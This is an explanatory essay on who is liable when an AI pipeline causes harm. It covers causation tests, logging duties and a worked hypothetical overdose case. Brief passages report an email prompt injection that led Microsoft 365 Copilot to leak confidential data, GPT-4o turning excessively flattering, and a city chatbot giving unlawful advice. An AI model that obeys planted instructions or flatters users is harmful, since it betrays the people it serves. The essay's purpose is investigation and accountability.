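# Attributing Liability for AI Harms Among Human Inputs and Model Components

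## AI pipelines, kinds of error and what liability decides

Liability for AI harms concerns who is legally responsible, usually for paying compensation, when a system that uses AI injures someone or damages property. Most such systems are pipelines, in which people and sensors supply information, one or more models interpret it and choose an action, and other software carries out that action, sometimes after a person has approved it. When the action does harm, an investigator has to find where in the pipeline things went wrong, and a court or an insurer has to decide which of the people and firms involved should bear the loss.

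### Who stands along a pipeline

Most people could not use an AI model on its own. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from a software industry group, compares the model to an engine and the AI system to the car around it. The developer makes a model or another software component, the integrator combines components into a working system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For example, one firm may build a model that summarises text, a second may put it inside a document-management program, and a third may use that program to search its own contracts. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists fine-tuners, who train an existing model further for a narrower task, as a separate group, while BSA counts some of them as integrators.

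Two more roles usually belong to individuals. The user gives the system its inputs or instructions, and the approver accepts or rejects its output before it takes effect. One party can hold several roles. A security company that writes network-monitoring software and runs it on its own systems is both developer and deployer. A shopper who confirms a purchase an AI assistant proposed is both user and approver.

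The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, gives a fuller example. A healthcare provider hires a contractor to build a diagnostic system. The contractor obtains a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, and trains it further on medical data that a specialist firm has helped to prepare. A software company writes the program around it. Counting the foundation model's developer, five organisations have contributed to the system, and those closer to the patient do not necessarily have more influence over it. The provider could stop using the tool at any time but may have had little say in its design, while the data firm may have affected the system a great deal without ever meeting a patient.

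Knowledge is just as scattered. According to BSA, developers know how they built a model but generally not how others use it, while deployers know how they use it but not how it was trained. BSA concludes that each firm's duties should fit its role. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but it also suits companies that sell software to others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers may keep what they know confidential, may not realise that they have created a risk, or may jointly create one that appears only when their components run together. In that last case, perhaps no single supplier could have foreseen the danger, and fitting duties to roles does not settle whose duty it was to prevent it.

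### Kinds of error

A human input error occurs when a person gives wrong or outdated information or instructions, or leaves out something needed. For example, if someone orders groceries through an AI assistant and gives their old address, the groceries go to the wrong home even though every later step works correctly.

A perception error occurs when a component misreads the world or a document. For example, a car-park camera might read the 8 on a number plate as a B, so that the wrong person is billed. *OSReward* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI systems that operate computers, includes in this category misreading on-screen text, overlooking error messages and detecting buttons that do not exist.

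A reasoning flaw occurs when a component draws a wrong conclusion or skips a check even though it had enough information to get it right. For example, a travel assistant has both timetables but books a connection that leaves before the first train arrives. *OSReward* defines these flaws the same way: the system perceives its surroundings correctly but cannot form a sound plan. *AgentRx* (2026) is a method for diagnosing failures from the logs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over several steps. One useful question in its checklist for departures from instructions is whether all the required information was already available at the step being examined. If it was not, the investigator should look further up the pipeline.

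Finally, a person may fail to catch an agent's error. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an agent to phone somebody. The agent misunderstands the command, and the user, who is supposed to approve the action, does not notice in time to correct it. The misdirected call therefore involves errors by both the agent and the user.

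Such combinations are common enough that researchers write rules for them. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, lets an analyst record several kinds of error in one run if the record supports each, but not give a single mistake several labels. It also lists unit mistakes among a model's calculation errors. When a person types the wrong unit, the same mistake is a human input error, so the classification depends on who made the mistake as well as what it was.

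The boundary is hardest to draw when a component accepts bad information that it could have checked. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) identifies a recurring failure in which a user describes the state of a device imprecisely and the agent accepts the description, despite having a diagnostic tool that would settle the matter. The user's report is a human input error, and the agent's failure to check it is a reasoning flaw. The paper does not count the failure against the agent when the necessary information was absent.

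Some errors fall outside these categories. *OSReward* has separate headings for memory errors and for action errors, such as clicking in the wrong place while following a sound plan. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 software projects and sorted them into 34 types. The leading root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in the external software a project relied on (21.9%). Many of these faults occur where components connect, which is where the integrator works. But the researchers counted software bugs rather than injuries and filtered out user mistakes as noise, so their figures do not show how often human input causes harm.

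Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) warn in *SETA* that a small upstream fault can spread through a pipeline and cause a serious failure of the whole system, and that the first component to fail a test may not be where the fault began.

### Cause, fault and payment

Once the errors are known, people tend to ask who was "responsible", which can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal responsibility, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. For a victim's damages claim, it is enough to distinguish three questions: what caused the harm, who was at fault, and who pays.

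Cause is a matter of fact. For Porter and colleagues, something need only be *a* cause of the harm, not the sole or most important one, and objects and events can be causes as well as people, so a camera can cause an injury. Fault is a judgment about whether a person's or firm's conduct fell short of what the law required. Payment is the legal consequence, and someone who did nothing wrong can still have to pay.

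In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), an employee drives carelessly on company business and causes a collision. The employer may have to pay even though the driver was at fault. *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI, likewise notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm. Porter and colleagues, however, treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are consistent only if that condition can be met by someone for whom the liable party is responsible, such as an employee.

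### What a claimant has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. The most familiar example is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To succeed, a claimant generally has to establish five elements, all of which are present when a motorist looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian. Motorists owe pedestrians a duty of reasonable care, and looking at the phone is a breach of that duty. It is also the factual or but-for cause, since the collision would not have happened without it. It is a proximate cause too, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to attach liability, usually because the harm was foreseeable. The pedestrian's injury is the damage. Under the ordinary English civil standard, the claimant must show that causation is more likely than not. The but-for test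 is hard to apply when two errors overlap, so lawyers have devised other tests for those cases.

The Law Commission uses an imaginary household robot to show how some elements of liability can be present without others. The robot has passed an enormous number of tests without hurting anyone, but then injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody knows whether it mistook the infant for rubbish, which would be a perception error, or concluded that the home would be cleaner if it stopped the infant from making a mess, which would be a reasoning flaw.

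The difference may not matter for foreseeability, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable in English negligence law, and the exact mechanism need not be. The claim could still fail on breach, because firms that took every reasonable precaution were not careless. The lack of an explanation matters most for factual cause, because if nobody can explain the robot's behaviour, the family may struggle to prove that better design or training would have prevented the injury.

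Strict liability removes one of these obstacles because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Its main example is liability for defective products. The claimant must still show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect was both the factual and the proximate cause of the injury. One argument for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against a loss more easily than the individual its product injured.

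That argument rests on compensation, which is one of the two chief aims of tort law, along with deterrence. (The Congressional Research Service adds punishment, for which courts reserve a separate award in exceptional cases.) What an investigation must establish depends on the aim. Compensation requires only that someone with money pays, but deterrence works only if the cost reaches someone who could have prevented the harm. For example, if a car-park operator refunds every motorist its camera misidentifies, the motorists are no worse off, but the camera's maker has little reason to improve it unless the operator can pass the cost back.

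Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, takes an economic view of deterrence, in which the law should encourage the level of care that minimizes the total cost of precautions and injuries to society. That level still allows some errors, because they are unavoidable in a system that people use often enough and each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

### Why the search ends with people and firms

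Neither aim can work on the AI system itself. It is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no assets to pay with. The Law Commission concludes that a claimant must find a human or an organisation to hold to account, and warns of "liability gaps" where there is none. It adds that these gaps are not always a defect in the law, since many harms that people do to one another also have no remedy. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that coordinates legal statements on English law, started from the same premise in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, it concluded that English law can generally deal with AI harms without a wholly new regime.

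New York City's MyCity chatbot shows why it can still be hard to work out who is responsible. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts that the chatbot told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips and dismiss employees for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers. Jordi Weinstock and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who compare AI systems and their owners to dogs and their owners, consider this case manageable because the system has an identifiable owner, who should correct the errors and compensate anyone they harm. Weinstock worries more about an agent that divides a task among thousands of others, after which no human can easily reconstruct what happened.

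Some scholars propose making the AI system a legal person. Herbosch objects that lawmakers would have to define its legal capacity, give it an estate and appoint humans to represent it. More capable systems may have less need for representatives, but they would still need an estate to compensate anyone, and some person or firm would have to supply the assets.

People's intuitions differ from the legal rule. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants saw the AI as more of a cause when it chose the means, or both the goal and the means. They also judged the developer highly causal despite its distance from the outcome, and this reduced the causality they attributed to the human user but not to the AI.

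Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign blame when told that an AI system cannot legally bear fault. They asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as mock jurors and divide fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system; 36% blamed the AI. The researchers then told participants that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the records that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. The range is too wide to establish the size of the effect, but the shift is a concern for victims because their own share of fault can reduce or eliminate their compensation.

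### The dosing case

In a hypothetical accident that involves all three kinds of error, a hospital uses an AI pipeline to prepare and deliver infusions. The hospital is the deployer, and the nurse who enters the patient's details is the user.

A child weighs 44 lb, or 20 kg. The correct dose is 15 mg of the drug per kilogram, so this child needs 15 × 20 = 300 mg. A dose above 500 mg is harmful.

The nurse enters 44 as kilograms, and the ordered dose becomes 15 × 44 = 660 mg. A camera then misreads the vial's label as 10 mg/ml when the drug's concentration is 20 mg/ml, so the pipeline calculates a volume of 660 ÷ 10 = 66 ml. That volume contains 66 × 20 = 1,320 mg. The planning model skips a maximum-dose check that would have stopped the infusion, and the child receives all 1,320 mg.

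| | Correct figure | Figure in the accident |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight used | 20 kg | 44 kg |
| Dose ordered | 300 mg | 660 mg |
| Concentration used | 20 mg/ml | 10 mg/ml |
| Volume delivered | 15 ml | 66 ml |
| Drug delivered | 300 mg | 1,320 mg |

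## Keeping records that make an error traceable

After an accident like this one, hospital staff might know only that the pump delivered 66 ml and that the child became ill. To work back to the error, an investigator needs a trace, which is a time-ordered log of one run of the pipeline. It covers inputs, model outputs, tool calls (requests that a model makes to other software) and human decisions.

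### What a trace should contain

Tracing an error requires records of more than the model's inputs and outputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and other code around the model. In an example it gives, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because this surrounding code does not show it all the error messages. This would look like a reasoning flaw in a log of the model alone, but comparing the messages the software produced with those that reached the model would point to the integrator's code.

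The log should record the user's input exactly as given, along with its units, the user's name, and the source and age of the information. If a parcel goes to a customer's old address, the original entry shows whether the customer typed that address or the software substituted it for a correct one, and the age of the information shows whether the company used an outdated copy.

Sensor logs should include the original image or reading as well as the component's interpretation of it. If a parking company stores only the registration number that its software extracted, it cannot later show whether the software misread a clear plate or the camera photographed a muddy one. The software's developer may be at fault for misreading a clear plate, but is not at fault for mud on the plate.

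Records of a model's version, settings and system prompt (the standing instructions from a developer or integrator) help investigators establish who changed the system and when. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Without a dated copy of the prompt, an outsider could have mistaken this for a fault in the model's training. Errors are harder to trace when several changes interact. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company suggested that several changes that had looked beneficial individually might have caused the problem in combination. Ezell and colleagues therefore also want developers to log changes to training data, training methods and surrounding code. Investigators need the same details to rerun the pipeline, although a second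 run may not produce the same output.

The log should keep full copies of the documents the model retrieved, since a web page may have changed by the time anyone investigates. A copy shows whether the document was wrong or the model misread it, and can also reveal an attack. In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public accounts whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning to find out.

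A log of tool calls can settle disputes between the model's supplier and the tool's supplier. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting security incidents that involve agents, distinguishes a tool malfunctioning from an agent choosing the wrong tool, passing it the wrong arguments or making calls in the wrong order. For example, if a traveller ends up with too little foreign currency, the log can show whether the agent asked the converter for the wrong currency or the converter returned the wrong amount. It also helps to record the tool's state before and after each call. The contents of a shopping basket, for instance, show whether an agent added an unwanted item or the item was already there.

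Many models work through a problem in writing before they act. This text can show which assumption led to an action, though it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Alerts need separate entries that record when and on which screen they appeared, because a warning that the software generated but never displayed is not evidence against the approver.

Records of human approval are easy to neglect. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, when the evidence they need includes a named reviewer with the authority to decide. For each run, the log should also show what the approver saw, for how long, what they decided, and how much else they had to review that day. Without the workload, viewing time could make an approver look more careless than they were. Someone who approves a ten-page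 report after four seconds cannot have read it, but if they had three hundred more to clear that day, the deployer's staffing is also in question.

Identity is harder to record when one agent passes work to another. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the cause of an incident may be the agent that began the task, the second agent's input data, a malicious agent or tool, or faulty communication between agents. An agent identifier, a label that stays with one agent through all its messages and tool calls, would let an investigator follow the task from one agent to the next. Ezell and colleagues propose storing an identifier for the model or component with each log, along with anonymised identifiers for the user and session.

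An identifier leads to a liable party only if somebody keeps a register linking it to a person or firm. It also cannot supply information missing from the log. For example, when an agent operates a browser, its log may not show whether the agent or the user accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

### Separating the errors in the dosing case

An investigator can find each error in the dosing case by comparing an entry in the trace with evidence of what that entry should have been.

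| Error | Entry in the trace | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit for the weight | 44 kg, with the nurse's name and the time | The scale's reading of 44 lb |
| Misread label | 10 mg/ml, from the camera's software | The stored image of the vial, which reads 20 mg/ml |
| Skipped check | An order for 660 mg and no call to the maximum-dose check | The 500 mg limit in the planning model's instructions |

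The wrong weight is the hardest error to find from the trace alone, because 44 kg is an ordinary weight for an older child. The investigator needs the scale's record or the patient's chart to find the error, and the nurse's original keystrokes to determine who caused it. If the nurse typed "44 lb" and the form dropped the unit, the integrator is responsible for the error.

The stored image of the label shows whether the camera's software misread clear print. If the print was smudged, the investigator would also have to ask how the vial came to be in use. If the hospital had kept only the software's output, it would have to find the vial, which staff may have thrown away.

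A skipped check leaves no log entry unless somebody designs the log to include one. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. Under that definition, the pipeline could record that a maximum-dose check was due and that no result arrived. The investigator would then look for the tool call. If there was none, the planning model skipped the check, but if the call went unanswered, the checking tool failed. The model had enough information to detect the danger, because the 660 mg order exceeded the limit even with the label misread.

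### Clocks and tamper-evident storage

Who was at fault can depend on the order of events, and components often have separate clocks. Suppose an office computer logs a manager's approval of a payment at 10:00:06, and a fraud detector logs an alert at 10:00:08. The alert seems to have come too late. But if the detector's clock is five seconds fast, the alert actually came at 10:00:03, and the manager had three seconds to see it before approving the payment. To prevent such errors, the components can regularly synchronize their clocks with a common time server and log any remaining difference. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, would require a system's documentation to justify the accuracy of any timestamps. It also recommends that log entries follow the order of events where technically feasible.

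An investigator must also be able to tell whether anyone has altered the log. One method is a hash chain, which uses a hash function to turn any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but even a tiny change gives a different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same string.

In the dosing case, let r₁ be the weight entry, r₂ the camera's reading and r₃ the plan. The logging software computes a hash for each entry in turn, including the previous hash each time:

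- h₁ = H(r₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

Suppose someone later changes the weight in r₁ from 44 kg to 20 kg to protect the nurse. Anyone who recomputes h₁ will get a different string from the stored one. Replacing only h₁ does not hide the change, because h₂ depends on h₁ and h₃ depends on h₂, so the person has to recompute every later hash too.

Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite the entire hash chain. The firm therefore needs to send its latest hash at short intervals, perhaps every hour, to an outsider such as its insurer. A rewritten chain will no longer match the outsider's copy. The outsider needs only the hash and does not have to receive any patient data.

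A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. Someone could also alter the most recent entries before the next hash goes out.

### Who holds the records, and for how long

No single party is likely to have a complete trace. In the dosing case, the hospital would probably hold the weight entry and the pump's record, while the integrator would hold the logs of the software that connects the components. If the planning model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may have the only copy of its written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues add that users may hold details such as which accounts and permissions they gave an agent, and suggest that developers ask users to volunteer this information.

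Those parties may delete their records at different times. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A deployer that needs the developer's records for six months would therefore have to save its own copies or arrange longer storage by contract.

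Even six months may be too short. Some injuries take longer to appear, and a patient may not immediately connect an illness with a drug error. CEN's draft links retention to the kind of harm. If a harm would be irreversible, firms must keep the logs until people can identify and attribute it. This suits liability better than a fixed period, but firms would have to predict how long an injury might stay hidden. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even before anyone reports one.

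### Legal duties and standards

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest of these legal duties. Its record-keeping rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, monitor the systems after their sale and oversee their use. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result, but they need not include how long those people spent checking it.

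Article 19 requires a system's provider, usually the developer or integrator that markets it, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains a similar duty for deployers, and IAPP says the minimum is also six months unless other law provides otherwise. According to IAPP, many mid-sized companies have retention policies but cannot prove that these cover the AI systems in question. A firm that only supplies a model for someone else's system may be neither its provider nor its deployer, so the integrator may have to secure that firm's logs by contract.

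None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

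The amendment also allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to order firms under its direct supervision to keep data. The Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an injured person could not rely on it to gather evidence for a damages claim.

The hospital's pipeline would probably count as a medical device, and the Act's treatment of it could change again. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a law firm's guide, reports that lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices within the full scope of the Act. A separate proposal from December 2025 would remove them from the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could still write specific rules for them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU. The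 rules for machinery have already changed, and the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on logs, into the separate machinery regulation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment.

The technical standards are also late. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the international standard with a 2026 date, but the European version still has a draft number. Firms that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally adopted to support the Act, are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated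 in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management.

CEN's draft also has a narrower aim than attributing an injury. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A planning model could satisfy both conditions and still skip a check, so the log could meet the definition without explaining the injury.

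Vehicle rules are older and more specific. An event data recorder stores measurements such as speed and braking from the few seconds around a crash, and the EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. In December 2024, the US road safety regulator decided to extend the pre-crash recording period from 5 to 20 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires a separate record of when the system switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it.

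Together, these records can show how the car moved and whether the driver or the system was in control. Neither has to include the camera images that would show why the system failed to recognise an obstacle.

### Objections to detailed logging

**Privacy.** A trace of the dosing accident contains a child's medical details and a nurse's name, and a car's cameras film people who never agreed to it. Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions when a case warrants it. CEN's draft allows firms to limit what they log and to remove identifying details. But some of those details are evidence. If the hospital permanently deletes the nurse's identity, for example, it cannot check whether the nurse had the right training. Replacing names with codes, and keeping the list that links them in a separate, restricted file, would hide the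 nurse's identity from casual readers while letting investigators recover it.

Agreements to store nothing give more protection, but Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may rule out a full investigation, and propose strict limits on which customers can have them.

System prompts and the code around a model can be valuable trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators examine them on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. They note that the British and American AI safety institutes worked with OpenAI to test its o1 model before release. Such an arrangement would work for official investigators, but an injured person suing the developer would usually need a court to order disclosure.

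**Storage.** A system that runs 10,000 times a day and stores 200 KB of text per run produces 2 GB a day, or about 366 GB in six months. Storing five 1 MB camera frames per run would add 50 GB a day, or about 9 TB in six months. Without backups, all of this would fit on one large hard drive.

Over ten years, the text would take up only about 7.3 TB, but the images would need about 183 TB. A firm could save space by deleting images after six months unless the run had triggered an alert. In the dosing accident, however, the planning model skipped the check that would have triggered one, so the image of the vial would survive only if someone connected the child's illness with the infusion within those six months.

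Besides needing storage, logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, as CEN's draft acknowledges. The draft would also require firms to document what happens if the log's memory fills up. These burdens seem modest for a system that can injure people, but they are harder to justify for a program that recommends films.

The firm that writes the log may be the one that caused the harm. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings, and that outsiders cannot hold developers accountable using records they never see. Litigation against Tesla has already involved a dispute over who owns crash data.

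If an outsider holds hashes of a log, later changes to it can be detected. If the hospital and the developer each log every message that passes between them, comparing the two logs can reveal entries that were false or missing from the start. CEN's draft also allows a logging component outside the AI system, which an independent firm could run.

It is harder to stop a firm from designing a log that omits awkward events. The draft lets organisations choose which events to log according to risk, but requires them to explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. If the dosing pipeline's integrator had decided not to log skipped safety checks, an investigator could at least ask it to defend that choice.

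## Testing which error caused the harm

A complete trace can show that all three errors in the dosing case occurred: the wrong weight, the misread label and the skipped check. But an error can occur without causing the harm, so the investigator also has to work out what would have happened without each one.

### The but-for test

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which is the general standard for factual cause in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US law. The table below applies the test to the dosing case, where doses above 500 mg are harmful.

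| What the investigator corrects | Dose ordered | Volume delivered | Drug delivered | Harmful? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 660 mg | 66 ml | 1,320 mg | Yes |
| Weight only | 300 mg | 30 ml | 600 mg | Yes |
| Label reading only | 660 mg | 33 ml | 660 mg | Yes |
| Weight and label reading | 300 mg | 15 ml | 300 mg | No |
| Skipped check only | 660 mg | 0 ml | 0 mg | No |

Neither the wrong weight nor the misread label passes the test, because either error alone would have caused an overdose. The skipped check passes, since doing it would have stopped the infusion.

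The nurse and the camera's developer can each blame the other's error. If the planning model's developer took reasonable care, the family might have nobody to claim against, even if the other two were careless.

The result also depends on how one describes the harm. Suppose any dose above 500 mg makes the child sick, but only a dose above 1,000 mg damages the kidneys. Correcting any one of the three errors would have prevented the kidney damage, so each is a but-for cause of it.

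Courts also imagine correcting a person's or firm's conduct, which may differ from correcting a component's output. The legal scholar David Robertson, cited in Weigand (2019), *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, explains that the court imagines the defendant's conduct changed only as far as the law required. If the camera's developer carelessly tested it only on clean labels, the court asks whether proper testing would have produced a camera that read this label correctly. If not, the careless testing did not cause the misreading.

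### When either cause would have been enough

Courts faced this problem long before AI. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The court treated the railway as a cause even though, as Kohn explains in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (2022), it was not a but-for cause, because the other fire would have done all the damage on its own.

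Lawyers often justify such results by calling the defendant's conduct a "substantial factor" in the harm. The phrase then spread to cases it did not fit. Stapleton notes in *Factual Causation* (2010) that American courts have also used it as a synonym for the but-for test, to exclude trivial injuries and to get around gaps in the evidence. In the dosing case, a jury could call all three errors substantial, or only one, without a clear reason. The third Restatement drops the phrase. Creedon and Gazda report in *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor* (2021) that Massachusetts's highest court abandoned it in 2021, except in cases about toxic substances.

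Section 27 of the Restatement has a narrower rule for multiple sufficient causes. Each of several acts counts as a factual cause if, without the others, it would have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time. If the camera had read the label correctly, the wrong weight would have been a but-for cause of a 660 mg overdose. If the nurse had entered the right weight, the misread label would have been a but-for cause of a 600 mg overdose. Both errors therefore count, provided that either dose would have caused the same illness at the same time. Weigand stresses that a sufficient cause is one that would in fact have caused the harm, not just one that could have.

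The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The wrong weight and the skipped check form such a set, because together they produce an overdose whether the camera reads 10 or 20 mg/ml. The skipped check alone would not be sufficient, so the wrong weight is necessary to the set and counts as a cause. The misread label also counts as a cause, because it forms a second sufficient set with the skipped check.

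NESS also covers errors too small to cause harm alone. In an example from the Restatement, seven defendants each release one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to injure someone. No defendant is a but-for cause or a sufficient cause, but each is a necessary element of a sufficient set of five. A comment on section 27 accepts this reasoning. Weigand objects that the comment goes beyond the section's wording, has little support in case law, and allows liability for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient. The same dispute could arise if seven software services each slightly delayed an emergency alert. The Restatement excuses trivial contributions, but only when the harm would have happened without them.

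Kohn reported in 2022 that the American Law Institute was debating whether to deny compensation when the other sufficient cause of the harm was nobody's fault. This could matter in AI cases because a camera can misread a label even when its developer took every reasonable precaution. The hospital could then argue that it owes nothing, because the misreading would have injured the child whatever weight the nurse entered.

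### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Two computer scientists, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, define an actual cause using equations. In the dosing case, let A, B and C equal 1 if the wrong weight, the misread label and the skipped check occurred, and 0 if they did not. Let H equal 1 if the child suffers harm. Then, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

H = C ∧ (A ∨ B)

The child suffers harm if the model skips the check and at least one of the other errors occurs. This assumes that the check, if run, would catch an overdose from either error.

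An arrow stands for an intervention. For example, [C ← 0] H = 0 means that if someone had made the model run the check, no harm would have followed. As Halpern (2015) sets out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event X = x is an actual cause of a harm φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. For some other value x′, and some set S of other variables held at values s, [X ← x′, S ← s] ¬φ. In words, changing X would have prevented the harm while S stayed at s.
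3. X = x includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match may cause a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing does not count as the cause.

Successive versions differ in which values they allow for s. The original 2001 version allows values that did not actually occur, as long as the harm would still follow if X kept its actual value. (The full condition also covers what happens when other variables return to their actual values.) The wrong weight is a cause under this version because, if the camera had read the label correctly, the harm would have depended on the weight: [A ← 0, B ← 0] H = 0, but [A ← 1, B ← 0] H = 1. The misread label is a cause for the same reason.

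Halpern's 2015 version of the definition lets the test hold other factors fixed only at values they actually had. With the label still misread, correcting the weight does not change the outcome, so neither error is a cause by itself. Together they are one cause, and each is part of it. The skipped check is a but-for cause, so it counts as a cause in every version. Halpern accepts that there is no convincing way to prove that one definition is right.

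The definition is most useful when one error prevents another from having any effect. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a customer's file an hour before a faulty clean-up script would have deleted it. The customer would have lost the file anyway, so the agent's mistake fails the but-for test. Section 27 does not help, because the deletions would have happened at different times. Halpern's method holds fixed the fact that the script deleted nothing. The file would then have survived without the agent's mistake, so that mistake is the cause and the script's fault is not.

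### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares

So far, this section has classified an error as a cause, part of a cause or neither. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2018) measure an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters must switch before any other vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1.

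In the dosing case, the harm depends on the wrong weight only after the label reading is corrected. That is one correction, so the wrong weight has a degree of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The misread label also has a degree of 1/2. The harm depends on the skipped check without any other correction, so the skipped check has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 2, so they cannot serve as shares of the harm.

The Shapley value gives shares that add up to 1. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that economists designed it to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who created it together. Applying it here means introducing the errors one at a time, in every possible order, and noting which error makes the harm occur in each order.

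| Order of the errors | Error that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Weight, label, check | Check |
| Weight, check, label | Check |
| Label, weight, check | Check |
| Label, check, weight | Check |
| Check, weight, label | Weight |
| Check, label, weight | Label |

The skipped check completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The wrong weight and the misread label each have a share of 1/6.

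These shares depend on how the check works. Suppose it compares only the *ordered* dose with the 500 mg limit. If the weight is right and the label misread, the order is for a safe 300 mg, so the check would allow an infusion that delivers 600 mg. Adding the wrong weight would raise the order to 660 mg and trigger the check, preventing the harm. Across the six orderings of the errors, the wrong weight now completes the harm once and prevents it once, so its share is zero. The misread label and the skipped check get 1/2 each. An investigator therefore needs to know how the check would have behaved in situations that never arose.

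### Why causal shares are not shares of fault

Suppose the hospital had added a second, independent check, and it had also failed. The harm would then require both checks to fail and at least one of the original errors to occur. The wrong weight's Shapley share would fall from 1/6 to 1/12, even though the nurse had done the same thing.

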